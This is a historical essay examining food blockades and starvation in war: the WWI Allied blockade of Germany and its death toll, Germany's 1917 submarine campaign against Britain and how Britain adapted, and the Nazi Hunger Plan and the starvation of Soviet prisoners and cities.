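In *The Pity of War* (1998), Niall Ferguson rejected the official figure as "fantastic" and said there was no evidence that anyone starved. He noted that the death rate among German women rose from 14.3 per thousand in 1913 to 21.6 during the war, while the English rate rose from 12.2 to 14.6. *Starving Them Out* replies that these numbers support the opposite conclusion. With about 32.5 million women and girls in Germany, an increase of 7.3 per thousand means about 237,000 additional deaths in one year.

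The reply is sound, although the essay exaggerates the contrast with England by comparing totals for countries of different sizes. Deaths per thousand women rose three times as much in Germany as in England. The wartime year was probably 1918, so both increases include influenza deaths. Subtracting the English increase as a rough allowance for the epidemic leaves 4.9 deaths per thousand, or about 160,000 deaths among German women and girls in one year, which is too many to dismiss.

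Hundreds of thousands of German civilians almost certainly died because of wartime conditions, but these estimates don't show how many of them the blockade killed. Roerkohl, who cites the highest figure, says the blockade cannot be solely responsible and also blames government failures, the farm lobby and the army's unlimited powers. Multiplying the deaths by the blockade's share of the missing food would not give the number either, because deaths rise steeply once people eat less than the minimum they need. Many might have survived with only a little more food.

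### The heights and weights of German children

Critics have long suspected Germany of exaggerating the death figures for propaganda. Cox found independent evidence in the measurements that German school doctors and trained teachers regularly took of children, usually to the nearest millimetre. A German relief committee published the results in 1924, as 2,426 group averages based on 590,088 individual measurements. They cover boys and girls aged six to twenty between 1914 and 1924, except 1915, when nobody recorded the data.

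Cox used the type of school children attended to identify their social class, since wealthy parents and workers sent their children to different schools. She could assign 350,695 measurements to the working class, 82,134 to the middle class and 142,625 to the upper class. In peacetime, upper-class children were already 5.1 centimetres taller and 3 kilograms heavier than working-class children of the same age and sex.

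She then compared each year with 1914, adjusting for age, sex, region and class.

| Year | Height compared with 1914 (cm) | Weight compared with 1914 (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1916 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| 1917 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| 1918 | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| 1919 | −1.7 | −0.6 |
| 1920 | −1.5 | −0.1 |
| 1921 | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| 1922 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| 1923 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| 1924 | +1.4 | +2.9 |

Strictly speaking, these numbers describe working-class children, though Cox presents them as changes for German children overall. Her model uses working-class children as the reference group and lets the other classes change separately. The working-class children's loss of 1.8 centimetres was about a third of the pre-war height gap between them and the upper class.

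Children's weight responds quickly to food, but their height lags by about a year. Their heights were still normal in 1916, which suggests that they ate reasonably well in 1915, even though many families were already short of some foods. The sharp fall came after the turnip winter.

Middle- and upper-class children also lost height and weight, but their heights recovered slightly in 1918, when working-class children reached their lowest point. Cox thinks wealthier parents were buying food on the black market. The wealthier children's heights declined again in 1919, possibly because prices had become too high or there was less to buy. Teenage boys fared worse than teenage girls. Cox is cautious about the reason, but boys of that age need about a third more calories, so equal portions would have left them hungrier.

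In *Hunger games*, Cox concludes from the same data that the blockade caused severe malnutrition among children. The measurements are strong evidence of malnutrition but much weaker evidence of its cause, because a child short of potatoes loses weight in the same way whether the British navy or German farmers caused the shortage. They also leave out infants, and children who died before anyone could measure them.

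They do weaken Ferguson's picture of Germans merely putting up with nasty substitutes for sausages and beer. They fit better with the historian Avner Offer's argument that Germans ate less and were sometimes hungry but did not starve. An average loss of 1.8 centimetres points to prolonged underfeeding across a large population, which can be very serious for the poorest without being a general famine.

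Working-class children recovered quickly, regaining their 1914 weight by 1922 and growing taller than before the war by 1923. Wealthier children recovered more slowly, and upper-class children were still shorter in 1923 than in 1914. Cox attributes the difference to foreign food aid. Herbert Hoover directed the delivery of about 1.3 million tons of food to Germany after the armistice, some of it donated and some paid for by Germany. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker relief organisation, then opened kitchens for children on 26 February 1920. Doctors sorted the children into four groups by nutritional condition, and the Quakers fed the two worst-nourished groups. Each child got an extra meal of 670 to 750 calories, six days a week. At one point in 1922, the kitchens fed just over a million children in a day.

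The poorest children got most of the aid and recovered fastest, so Cox's explanation is plausible. But she did not compare children who ate at the kitchens with similar children who did not. Working-class children had also regained most of their lost weight by 1920, when the kitchens were just opening, which suggests Hoover's earlier shipments and the end of the blockade mattered too. The very large gains in 1924 are less certain because their margin of error is about seven times that for 1923.

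### Steel, fuel and rubber in 1918

To work by denial, the blockade had to leave soldiers short of food or equipment. German soldiers ate adequately, and hunger among children did not directly weaken the army.

German industry declined mostly for lack of workers. In August 1916 the army wanted a large increase in iron and steel for the Hindenburg Programme, its plan to expand war production. The producers warned that they had enough raw materials but too few men. Two-thirds of the industry's original workforce was already at the front, and the prisoners, women and boys who replaced them produced less. By October 1918 steel production had fallen to 80 percent of its early 1914 level and iron production to 60 percent. Coal output fell too, because the mines lacked workers, investment and timber for pit props.

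Kramer calls it "nonsensical" to blame the blockade for the fall in iron and steel. Germany had its own coal and limestone, and Swedish ore still crossed the Baltic freely, though Germany had to pay for it in scarce foreign currency. He attributes the poor productivity to inexperienced workers. Osborne's supporters can point to British reports that productivity had already fallen markedly in 1915, when food was getting scarce. Hunger probably also made these workers less productive, but nobody has separated its effect from that of inexperience.

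The blockade had little effect on Germany's supply of some materials. Before the war, planners had expected stocks of rubber and non-ferrous metals in the Ruhr to last only three months. Germany stretched them by stopping exports, cutting civilian use and taking supplies from occupied countries, and it tripled its production of non-ferrous metals. In 1918 it still had enough of these metals to make munitions for at least another year.

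Oil was much harder to replace. Germany imported 90 percent of what it used, mostly from the United States, and the occupation of Romania made up only part of the loss. By 1918 shortages of petrol, lubricants and rubber were seriously restricting the army's movements. In mid-October Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded an army group, wrote that the lorries were short of fuel. He expected the air force to be grounded within two months if Austria left the war and Romanian petrol stopped.

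Kramer thinks shortages of oil and industrial materials did more to shift the military balance than the shortage of food. He attributes them mostly to Germany's enemies owning the resources, and partly to the blockade and Germany's inability to pay. This understates the blockade's role in the oil shortage. The United States was neutral until April 1917, and for more than two years Allied control of the sea was the main thing that kept American oil from Germany.

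### Whether hunger broke Germany

Osborne considers the blockade Britain's main contribution to victory. *Starving Them Out* agrees, and says that after a slow start the blockade broke German morale. In early 1917 the United States, still neutral, proposed that Britain let food through to Germany if Germany gave up its submarine campaign. Britain refused, which shows that its leaders expected hunger to help them win, but the refusal isn't evidence of how much hunger achieved.

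Kramer argues that the Allies won on the battlefield. The blockade was almost complete by 1918, yet Germany had more food than in the previous year, because the potato and grain harvests of 1917 were much better. If hunger had decided the war, Germany should have collapsed in the turnip winter. Kramer also says that civilian morale played no part in the high command's decision to stop fighting. He traces the opposite view largely to Generals Ludendorff and Hindenburg, who claimed after the war that civilians had stabbed an undefeated army in the back.

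He quotes Albrecht Philipp, a member of the German parliament, who in 1927 told its inquiry into the defeat that food had been fearfully short since 1916, but not short enough to justify suddenly giving up in autumn 1918. Philipp saw no sign that another winter of war would have made things much worse. But Philipp may have been biased, because he belonged to a nationalist party, and anyone who blamed the revolution on disloyalty had a reason to play down the hunger behind it.

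Cox's measurements also complicate the claim that food was better in 1918. Working-class children weighed less that year than in 1917, and less again in 1919. Kramer says the 1918 diet had more calories but less fat and protein. The extra food may also have gone to people who could pay for it, which would fit the slight recovery in the heights of middle- and upper-class children. The national food supply could therefore have improved while the families of miners and factory workers became hungrier.

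Even so, Kramer has the stronger case about the decision to end the war. The generals asked for an armistice after defeats in the field, when their army was running out of fuel. Those facts explain why the commanders gave up better than they explain why, in Ludendorff's view, the army was losing its cohesion at the end of September. Many soldiers who were eating adequately had wives and children at home who were not, and presumably knew it. Historians can estimate how much petrol the army had left much more easily than they can measure how that knowledge affected the soldiers' willingness to fight.

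## Germany's submarine blockade of Britain

German submarines tried to starve Britain in 1917, but average food consumption there barely fell, even though Britain's reliance on imports should have made it much easier to starve than Germany. Before the First World War, Britain produced only about 35 percent of the calories it ate, while Germany produced 80 percent, according to *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1*, a University of Warwick working paper by Broadberry and Vonyó (2025). *The First World War and Working-Class Food Consumption in Britain* (Gazeley and Newell, 2010) puts imports at about 60 percent of Britain's calories, slightly below the 65 percent implied by the Warwick figure.

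Free trade had made Britain dependent on foreign grain, which it had let in cheaply since the 1840s. British wheat output fell by 28 percent between 1885 and 1913. Germany protected its grain farmers with tariffs that eventually reached about 40 percent, and its wheat output rose by 60 percent over the same years. By 1914 about four-fifths of Britain's wheat and flour came from overseas.

### The decision to sink ships without warning

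Germany's first submarine campaign, in 1915, did too little damage to threaten Britain's food supply. Germany had begun the war with 33 submarines, and British losses averaged 83,000 gross tons a month. (Gross tonnage measures a ship's volume, not the weight of its cargo.) In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* with many Americans aboard, and Germany restricted its attacks after the United States protested.

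The rules of war at sea required a warship to stop a merchant ship, search it and get the crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to shoot or ram. Britain made surfacing riskier by sending out armed ships disguised as merchant ships (Gay, 2026, *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats*). The German navy wanted *unrestricted submarine warfare*, in which submarines torpedoed any ship near Britain, including neutral ones, without warning. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg resisted this throughout 1916 because he expected it to bring the United States into the war.

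By the end of 1916 Germany was fighting a war of attrition against richer enemies, and the army had few ideas left. On 8 January 1917 Field Marshal Hindenburg, the army's commander, said that the situation could not get any worse. The next day Germany's leaders agreed to begin the submarine campaign on 1 February.

### Holtzendorff's calculation

Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, chief of the Admiralty Staff, had sent Hindenburg the navy's case on 22 December 1916. Herwig, in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, describes the team of economists, bankers and grain merchants who helped him to prepare it. The argument of Holtzendorff (1916) and his experts had six steps:

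1. About 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain, including 3 million tons of neutral ships.
2. Submarines would sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million tons in five months.
3. Fear would keep two-fifths of the neutral ships, or 1.2 million tons, away from Britain.
4. British sea traffic would therefore fall by 39 percent in five months.
5. Britain would run short of bread, fats and the timber that propped up its coal mines.
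6. Hunger, riots and panic would make Britain ask for peace before August 1917, too soon for American help to matter.

The arithmetic in the first four steps is correct, since 4.2 million tons is 39 percent of 10.75 million. A second English version, Holtzendorff's *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare* (1916), has traffic falling *to* 39 percent. That must be a mistake, because he then discusses how Britain would cope with the remaining three-fifths.

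But Holtzendorff counted every ship sunk as a loss to the fleet that supplied Britain, even though some would be serving other countries, and he made no allowance for new ships. Herwig adds that Holtzendorff ignored the rest of the world's shipping, some of which Britain could requisition.

The last two steps depended on guesses about Britain's wheat supply and its people. Holtzendorff's experts thought Britain had enough wheat for about 12.5 weeks. After the poor harvests of 1916, they expected North America to have almost none to spare from February, so Britain would have to fetch wheat from as far away as Australia, tying up another 720,000 tons of shipping. Holtzendorff also thought Britain could not ration food as Germany had, because it lacked the officials and its people lacked the discipline. He dismissed convoys, groups of merchant ships sailing together under escort, as convenient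 targets.

### What the submarines achieved

The submarines sank about 3 million tons of shipping in the first five months, almost exactly what Holtzendorff had forecast. They averaged 629,862 tons a month in the first four months and 506,069 in the next two. Losses peaked at 881,000 tons in April 1917, when Admiral Jellicoe, the head of the Royal Navy, told an American admiral that he could see no solution. According to the magazine Countryfile, Britain had six weeks' supply of wheat left.

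Germany did this with few boats. It had 111 submarines when the campaign began, half the number a 1914 German naval study had considered necessary. Many were always under repair or travelling, and Herwig estimates that only about 32 were on patrol at any time.

The forecast failed at the fourth step. Britain imported 44.3 million tons of goods in 1916 and 37.3 million in 1917, a fall of 16 percent. The comparison with the 39 percent fall Holtzendorff predicted is inexact, because he was forecasting shipping capacity after five months and these figures are cargo weights for whole years. But the gap is large, and part of the fall was deliberate, since the British government decided in February 1917 to cut imports by 500,000 tons a month to make room for essentials.

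### How Britain got past August 1917

In the first months of the blockade, the government's ability to choose what the remaining ships carried mattered more than the best-known British responses, which were convoys, ploughing up pasture and rationing. Those measures came too late to explain why Britain survived Holtzendorff's deadline. Convoys were not fully running until the summer of 1917, the ploughing campaign produced its big harvest in 1918, and national rationing began in July 1918.

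Grain needed little of Britain's shipping space. Herwig puts the country's requirement at 15,000 tons a day, which four ships could deliver. This comes to about 5.5 million tons a year, or 15 percent of what Britain imported in 1917. Even if imports had fallen by 39 percent from their 1916 level, grain would have taken up only about a fifth of what was left. Meat, fats, iron ore and other cargoes were also essential, but Britain could lose a great deal of shipping and still import enough grain for bread. Holtzendorff's most serious error was probably to treat a general loss of shipping as a loss of food.

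The government made room for essential imports by giving up less urgent goods. It discouraged exports made from imported materials. Builders put up fewer houses, which freed timber for the mines, so the predicted coal crisis did not happen. Britain also let buildings and machines wear out without replacing them. Its net investment fell from an average of £77 million a year before the war to minus £28 million in 1916. These savings illustrate Olson's point about substitution, though they could not continue forever.

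Britain also used its ships more efficiently. It shortened voyages by buying more from North America and less from distant suppliers. North America's share of British imports by value rose from 25 percent in 1914 to 37 percent in 1916 and 49 percent in 1918. The army supplied extra dockworkers, 2,131 a day in January 1917 and 5,760 by July, so that ships spent less time in port. Broadberry and Vonyó do not estimate how much shipping each measure saved.

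The shift to North America was possible because the United States had more wheat than Holtzendorff's experts assumed. They took the poor 1916 harvest of 640 million bushels as normal, when recent harvests had been about 900 million. They also overlooked the stocks left over from 1915. Between July 1916 and July 1917, Americans reduced these stocks from 179 million bushels to 56 million, which released about 3.3 million tons, or roughly 23 weeks of British consumption at the rate the German experts assumed. Not all of this wheat went to Britain, but it made the long voyages to Australia avoidable.

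Millers made the wheat last longer by turning more of each grain into flour. They normally remove much of the husk and germ. The share of the grain that becomes flour is called the *extraction rate*. 1914-1918-online's *Food and Nutrition (Great Britain and Ireland)* (2025) gives a rate of 81 percent for the bread introduced in 1917 and 92 percent by the spring of 1918, an increase that would yield nearly 14 percent more flour from the same wheat. Bakers also mixed in flour from other grains. People disliked this dark "war bread", but Herwig credits it with saving about thirteen weeks' consumption of wheat flour in 1917–18.

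### Convoys and new ships

The Royal Navy doubted that convoys would work, and Prime Minister David Lloyd George had to push it into trying them. Grouping ships together left most of the ocean empty, and a submarine in the Atlantic was about as unlikely to find a convoy as a single ship. A submarine that did find one also had to face the escorts.

Between May 1917 and November 1918, 99.1 percent of the 16,693 ships that sailed in these convoys arrived safely. Submarines torpedoed 102 of them in convoy, and another 36 were lost after leaving it. Herwig counts 393 losses among 95,000 ships. The two counts must cover different sailings, but the loss rate is below 1 percent in both.

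Total sinkings fell from their April peak to under 300,000 tons in September and stayed around that level for the rest of the war. Convoys were probably the main reason, though the US Navy had also joined the fight against the submarines. Convoys had made little difference to the outcome by August 1917, but without them Britain would have had to keep finding savings while losing at least half a million tons of shipping every month.

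American shipyards then replaced the losses. From May 1918 the Allies and neutrals built more ships than they lost. Between January and October they gained a net 1.4 million tons of carrying capacity. The United States alone gained 2.2 million, so the other countries together would have had a net loss of about 0.9 million tons.

### Ploughing and rationing

An acre of grain or potatoes feeds more people than an acre of grass for cattle, so from January 1917 a new Food Production Department set each county a target for ploughing up pasture. Local committees could order farmers to comply and could take over the land of those who did not. The government also guaranteed minimum grain prices.

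Verdon (2021), in *The food production campaign in the First World War*, shows how hard it was to meet ploughing targets in Derbyshire, a dairy county. Many farms lacked workers, horses or ploughs. One farmer had agreed to plough four acres but refused after the army took his son. The county's target fell from 35,000 acres to just under 30,000, and in April 1918 Derbyshire became the first English county to reach its quota.

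Nationally, Everyday Lives in War's *The Police as Ploughmen* puts the additional cropland at almost 3 million acres, short of the government's targets. Wheat output was 1.6 million tons in 1917, barely more than before the war, and 2.4 million in 1918. The increase covered about six weeks of national wheat consumption, less than half of what Herwig attributes to war bread. Farmers also grew about 1.5 million tons more potatoes in 1918 than in 1913, but produced less meat and milk. The 1918 harvest came only months before the armistice, so it would have mattered much more if the war had continued into 1919.

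Rationing also came late. Local schemes for sugar, butter and margarine began in December 1917, after long queues had formed, and meat followed in early 1918. The government subsidised bread and never rationed it. By the end of the war, the government was buying and selling 85 percent of the country's food. Rationing a few foods could not have saved much shipping in time for the crisis, but it shared out scarce supplies more fairly.

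Holtzendorff was partly right about unrest. Fraser's *Police as Ploughmen* reports that potatoes disappeared from sale for several months from February 1917, partly because farmers held them back when the government fixed prices. An official inquiry that year blamed strikes mainly on the cost of living and suspicions of profiteering. Britain lost more than half a million working days to strikes in November 1917. Strikes declined early in 1918 as rationing spread, but the timing alone does not prove that rationing caused the decline.

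### What people ate

Broadberry and Vonyó measure the result with figures from a 1928 history by William Beveridge, who had worked at the wartime Ministry of Food. Because children and adults need different amounts of food, the population is expressed as an equivalent number of average working men, each needing 3,300 calories a day.

| Calories per "man" | 1909–13 | 1917 | 1918 |
|---|---|---|---|
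| Flour, per week | 8,464 | 9,355 | 9,570 |
| Potatoes, per week | 1,408 | 1,488 | 2,029 |
| Butchers' meat, per week | 3,086 | 2,332 | 1,710 |
| Butter, per week | 1,346 | 845 | 732 |
| Sugar, per week | 3,236 | 2,232 | 2,065 |
| All food, per day | 3,442 | 3,320 | 3,358 |

In the worst year, average calorie intake was only 3.5 percent below its pre-war level. People ate less meat, butter and sugar, and more bread and potatoes. By 1918 flour and potatoes supplied half of all calories, up from 41 percent, according to *Food Production and Policy in the United Kingdom, 1914–1918* (1980). Herwig thinks civilians were probably eating more calories in 1918 than in 1914, but Beveridge's figures point to a small fall.

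The 1917 average was only 20 calories above the requirement, so some people must have been eating less than they needed. Gazeley and Newell looked for them in a June 1918 government survey of working-class households. They used the surviving returns of a 1904 survey to predict what these households would have eaten, given their incomes, family sizes and 1918 prices. Skilled workers' families were eating substantially fewer calories than in 1904, while unskilled workers' families had lost few or none. Fruit and vegetable consumption had collapsed, and with it the intake of vitamins A and C.

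This is almost the opposite of giving the most valuable workers priority for rations. But by 1918 factory canteens were serving up to a million meals a day, so a survey of household food may have missed much of what munitions workers ate.

Hunger does not appear to have killed large numbers of people in Britain. The death rate among women in England and Wales was 11.4 per thousand in 1917, lower than before the war, and its rise in 1918 coincided with the influenza pandemic. The historian Jay Winter argued that working-class health improved because wages rose and food was shared more equally. Others doubt this, and the poorest people in Ireland, then part of the United Kingdom, probably did worse. A study in 1915 found that working-class diets there already provided 259 fewer calories a day as prices rose, while Irish farms continued to export food to Britain. From 1917 the republican party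 Sinn Féin tried to stop these exports, which reminded many people of the famine of the 1840s.

Broadberry and Vonyó attribute Britain's survival to its flexibility, and Germany's hunger mainly to a 40 percent fall in its own farm output. They estimate that lost imports caused at most 27.6 percent of the fall in German food consumption. This assumes that food imports fell as much as all other imports, so the precise figure is doubtful. Geography and alliances also explain much of the contrast. Britain could adapt its diet and shipping because it still had access to American grain, which Germany had lost.

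### What the campaign cost Germany

The United States declared war on 6 April 1917, nine weeks after the campaign began. Holtzendorff had considered this acceptable because he thought American troops would lack the ships to cross in large numbers and American money could not replace lost shipping. He was right that the army would be slow to arrive, since only 225,000 American soldiers had reached France by the end of 1917. But his plan made no provision for Britain still fighting by then.

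By the summer of 1918, 10,000 Americans were landing in France every day, and submarines torpedoed no troopships on the way there. Almost half of the 962,000 soldiers whom the US Navy escorted to France travelled in German liners that the United States had seized in its own ports. Holtzendorff had expected sabotage to keep most of these ships out of use during the critical months.

American entry also eased Britain's financial problems. Herwig describes American credit as practically inexhaustible, but until the spring of 1917 money had limited Allied purchases abroad more than shipping had. Germany's attacks on shipping helped to remove this financial limit and turned the strongest neutral critic of the Allied blockade into a participant.

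Gay links the prospect of a large American army to another German gamble, the offensive of spring 1918. Germany tried to win before the Americans arrived in strength, and used up its best troops in the attempt. The submarine service lost 199 boats and 5,249 men, half its total force.

Germany might have done better to wait. The Russian monarchy fell in March 1917, and French soldiers mutinied that spring. Gay points out that German leaders could not have foreseen either event when they decided in January.

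## The Nazi Hunger Plan and starvation in the occupied Soviet Union

In the spring of 1941, as Germany prepared to invade the Soviet Union, German officials planned to feed their army and part of their own population with Soviet food. They expected tens of millions of Soviet citizens to starve as a result. Historians usually call this the Hunger Plan. Germany never carried out the plan as written, and its army never conquered most of the territory where the planners expected people to die. But between three million and a little over four million people died in German prison camps and in besieged Leningrad, most of them from hunger or from cold and disease that hunger made deadlier.

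### Backe's reasoning

The plan's main author was Herbert Backe, the state secretary, or second-ranking official, in the German food ministry. His family had lived in the Caucasus under the tsars, and he had written a dissertation on Russian grain farming. Kay (2013) reports in *The Purpose of the Russian Campaign* that Backe knew by 6 November 1940 that Hitler intended to attack the Soviet Union. Hitler made him keep the preparations secret even from his own minister.

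Backe and other Nazi leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of Germany's collapse in 1918. They believed that hunger at home had allowed Jews and communists to turn Germans against the war, a version of the stab-in-the-back story that Ludendorff and Hindenburg had spread. They concluded that German civilians had to be well fed, whatever the harm to other people.

By 1941 Britain was blockading Germany again, and the German government had cut the meat ration. Hitler wanted to restore it by the autumn, but the army would also need enormous amounts of food. If the soldiers in the east ate Soviet food, German farms could feed more civilians, and the railways could carry ammunition instead of flour.

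Backe thought Germany could get this food by occupying the south of the Soviet Union and stopping its grain from going north. The country as a whole had no large surplus, but the fertile black-earth region in the south, above all Ukraine, grew more than its people ate. The forested north and centre, which included Moscow, Leningrad and many Soviet factories, grew less than their people ate, and southern grain fed those cities.

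### The documents of May 1941

On 2 May 1941, seven weeks before the invasion, Backe and other senior officials met General Georg Thomas, head of the armed forces' War Economy and Armaments Office. A one-page record survives as Nuremberg trial document 2718-PS. Harvard Law School's *Memorandum About the result of today's discussion with the State Secretaries* (1941) is an English translation, although its catalogue entry wrongly gives the year as 1942.

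According to the record, Germany could continue the war only if Russia fed all of the German armed forces in the war's third year, beginning that September. If Germany took what it needed, "many millions of people" would certainly starve. The original German phrase, *zig Millionen*, is stronger and means tens of millions, as Arnold and Lübbers (2007) translate it in *The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht*.

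The officials ranked oilseeds and oilcake above grain. Fats had also been Germany's worst shortage in the First World War. The officials would let only certain Soviet industries reopen, such as those making vehicles, iron goods and textiles, or weapons that Germany lacked. They also wanted special troops to guard the vast areas between the main roads.

Three weeks later, on 23 May, the agricultural section of the Economic Staff East turned Backe's idea into detailed guidelines. Hermann Göring, who controlled Germany's economic planning, had set up this staff to exploit the conquered territory. The International Military Tribunal (1947) published long extracts from the guidelines in its trial record. The officials who wrote them wanted to:

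- cut off food to the whole forest zone and abandon its industry, along with the industry of the Urals;
- keep feeding the oil region south of the Caucasus, though it also depended on outside food, because Germany wanted its oil, cotton and metals;
- seize livestock in the north before the inhabitants could slaughter and eat it;
- feed two-thirds of the German armed forces from the east and the other third from France.

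They refused to ration food in the occupied areas, since ration cards would give the inhabitants a claim on the German administration.

The officials predicted that "many tens of millions of people" in the forest zone would become redundant and have to die or move to Siberia. But they ruled out moving people by rail, so most would have had no way to leave. They warned that sending southern grain to save these people would weaken Germany's ability to withstand the British blockade.

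### Taking food and removing the people who ate it

The Hunger Plan and a blockade both cut people off from food, but for different purposes. Britain blockaded Germany in the First World War to weaken it, and gained nothing directly from the food that Germans did not eat. Backe wanted the food itself, and the people of Moscow and Leningrad were an obstacle because they ate it. The guidelines described the aim as replacing overseas imports with imports from the east, which in the terms used for blockades was *import substitution* by conquest.

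Damaging Soviet production was a secondary aim, because German leaders expected to win within months and did not think they needed hunger to stop Soviet factories from making tanks. They wanted to close the northern factories partly so that Ukraine would have to buy manufactured goods from Germany and the rest of Europe, and pay for them with food.

Neither *denial* nor *punishment* describes the Hunger Plan well. A government that uses hunger to coerce an enemy has to offer to stop if the enemy gives in. Surrender would have left northern Russia just as hungry, because Germany would still have wanted the grain.

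The planners' own figures indicate that they meant to remove 20 to 40 million people. They estimated that the deficit zone took 5 to 10 million tons of food a year from the surplus zone, enough to supply that many people at the 250 kilograms of grain they assumed the average Soviet citizen consumed. The calculation is rough, since some of the food went to animals, but it closely matches the prediction of "many tens of millions". In mid-June 1941 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told his senior officers that food crises would reduce the Slavic population by 30 million.

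The same guidelines contain evidence that Germany could have obtained much of this grain without mass starvation. Cutting average consumption by 12 percent, from 250 to 220 kilograms, and giving horses less feed would have released almost as much grain as Russia once exported in peacetime. If spread evenly, the cut would have caused hardship but would not have killed tens of millions.

The planners preferred to cut off the north because they thought this would be easier to enforce. In Poland, France and Belgium, farms and cities were close together, and people got round German controls by buying from farmers. In the Soviet Union, the farms with surplus food were hundreds of kilometres from the big northern cities, so the planners thought they could stop this trade by holding the territory in between. They also regarded the Russians as permanent enemies of Europe, so they did not see the deaths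 as a reason to reject the plan.

### Whether it was a binding plan

Historians agree that Backe proposed mass starvation and that Hitler supported him, but disagree about how many other leaders accepted the idea and whether it ever became an order.

Christian Gerlach argued in *Kalkulierte Morde* ("Calculated Murders", 1999) that the Hunger Plan was a government programme, and that the military leadership as a whole had adopted it by the spring of 1941. Kay (2006), in *Germany's Staatssekretäre, mass starvation and the meeting of 2 May 1941*, argued that the officials at that meeting broadly agreed to kill millions of people by starvation. He compared the meeting to the Wannsee conference of January 1942, where senior officials discussed the murder of Europe's Jews. Kay wrote in 2013 that Backe's idea became state policy with the support of military leaders, ministries and politicians.

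Arnold and Lübbers think this reads far too much into one page. Kay argued that Alfred Rosenberg, the future minister for the occupied east, and General Alfred Jodl, the armed forces' operations chief, probably attended the meeting. But Rosenberg's diary dates his meeting with Thomas to 3 May, and other records place Jodl in a separate meeting with Rosenberg on 2 May. Arnold and Lübbers are convincing, and their evidence makes the meeting look narrower than Kay suggested.

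They also argue that the record describes what Backe demanded on Hitler's instructions, not a decision by the officials. Nobody voted on Hitler's decisions. Thomas had come to discuss organisation, and his memorandum three days later emphasised increasing production in the conquered territory. Hitler never signed the draft order instructing Göring on how to exploit the east. The general handbook for the economic staffs, the Green File, was less radical than the guidelines of 23 May.

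Lübbers (2010), in *Wehrmacht und Wirtschaftsplanung für das Unternehmen „Barbarossa“*, found stronger evidence in what Thomas did after the invasion. In July 1941 Thomas drew up questions for Hitler, including whether Germany should take so much food that whole regions starved and, if so, which ones. He would hardly have needed to ask if his office had already been carrying out an agreed plan.

But Thomas's questions also show that he knew about the idea and was prepared to ask where to apply it. On 31 July Backe told the officials in charge of the eastern economy that the population's needs had to come last. Thomas then passed on instructions that large areas would have to be left to themselves and starve. Lübbers emphasises that Thomas did not originate the policy, which is probably true, but his office still transmitted it.

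The two sides are closer than their articles suggest. Kay accepted that the planners had no clear idea how to carry out the policy, and called it a concept. Lübbers still calls it a "plan" because the officials stated their intention before the attack, though they could fulfil it only after a victory. The guidelines of 23 May also claimed approval from the "highest authorities".

Germany's leaders had probably approved mass starvation as an aim without giving the army a workable order to bring it about. The lack of such an order matters for judging individual generals. It made less difference to people in the occupied territory, because the officials who controlled their food expected them to starve and thought that acceptable.

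### Soviet prisoners of war

The army could starve prisoners more easily than anyone else because they were behind barbed wire and could not grow food, buy it from a farmer or walk to a village. Germany captured 3.35 million Soviet soldiers in the first six months of the war, and about 2 million of them, roughly 60 percent, died within months, according to NS-Dokumentationszentrum München's *Soviet prisoners of war*.

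By 1945 Germany had captured 5.7 million Soviet soldiers. The historian Christian Streit estimated that 3.3 million of them died, while Alfred Streim, a German prosecutor, put the number at about 2.5 million. The documentation centre's figures add up to more than 3 million. Not all of the dead starved. German units shot many, and typhus, dysentery and cold killed many more, although fewer would have died of disease and cold if they had had enough to eat.

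Four months before the invasion, German planners predicted that they would take 2 to 3 million prisoners, a million of them in the first six weeks. HistoryNet therefore rejects the argument, which some writers have made in the generals' defense, that the number of prisoners overwhelmed the army's supplies. Feeding so many people would still have been difficult, but the army had time to prepare and cannot plausibly have been surprised by the need.

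Streit argued that the army deliberately failed to prepare food so that the prisoners would die. Arnold and Lübbers consider this disproved and cite research into how the army registered its prisoners. But registration is weak evidence on this point, because an army can keep careful records of prisoners and still not feed them.

By the autumn of 1941 the generals could see that prisoners of war were dying and kept the rations low, so their intentions in June matter less. Stiftung Sächsische Gedenkstätten's *Wehrmacht and prisoners of war* concludes that the army intentionally set rations at a level that led to starvation. In November Eduard Wagner, the general in charge of the army's supplies, told a meeting of senior officers that prisoners who did not work were to starve.

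### Kharkiv, Kyiv and the failure of the plan

People in Kyiv and Kharkiv, which Germany had captured by late October 1941, went hungry even though both cities were in the grain-surplus region. The occupiers gave combat troops first priority for rations, followed by other troops in enemy territory, troops in Germany, German civilians and finally the occupied population. Unlike Ukrainian farmers, who could hide some of their harvest, city residents had to buy their food.

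The historian Karel Berkhoff found that the occupiers deliberately worsened the famine in Kyiv by stopping people from bringing food into the city. Kharkiv was close to the front, where troops took their food directly from the land. Lübbers describes how armies that stayed in one place created "zones eaten bare". The death tolls in both cities are much less certain than Leningrad's. Estimates of deaths from hunger in Kharkiv range from somewhat over 10,000 to about 30,000. Kyiv's population fell enormously, but evacuation, flight, deportation and the murder of the city's Jews account for so much of the decline that it cannot be used to estimate deaths from hunger.

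These famines were terrible but much smaller than Backe had predicted, mainly because Germany did not win. Moscow and the Urals, with their millions of consumers, remained under Soviet control. Germany took the Ukrainian grain that had fed them, and many Soviet civilians went hungry as a result, but the Soviet government could still ration what remained, find food elsewhere and move people east.

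Even behind its own lines, the German army had too few men to cut cities off from the countryside. The officials at the meeting of 2 May had foreseen this when they asked for special troops, but there were never enough staff and guards. Many city dwellers travelled to villages to trade clothes and household goods for food. According to Lübbers, the July instruction to let "large areas" starve was senseless, because people in farming districts were in little danger of starving if the Germans were not there to take their food.

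The army's immediate interests also conflicted with the plan. Commanders wanted order behind the front and needed people to repair railways, unload trains and clear snow. When food first ran short in the cities, some of them tried to help the inhabitants, with mixed results. Lübbers uses this to argue that the army had no general intention of starving civilians in the summer of 1941.

Their attitude changed as the campaign slowed. From early July the retreating Red Army destroyed supplies it could not take away. The German food ministry refused to send the army more from home, and Hitler and Göring kept raising their demands. Forced to choose between feeding their soldiers and feeding civilians, many commanders took the civilians' food. The hunger therefore came partly from decisions in Berlin and partly from an army that had planned for a short war and was now stuck in a ruined country.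 Berlin's refusal to send food also helped drive the army to take it locally.

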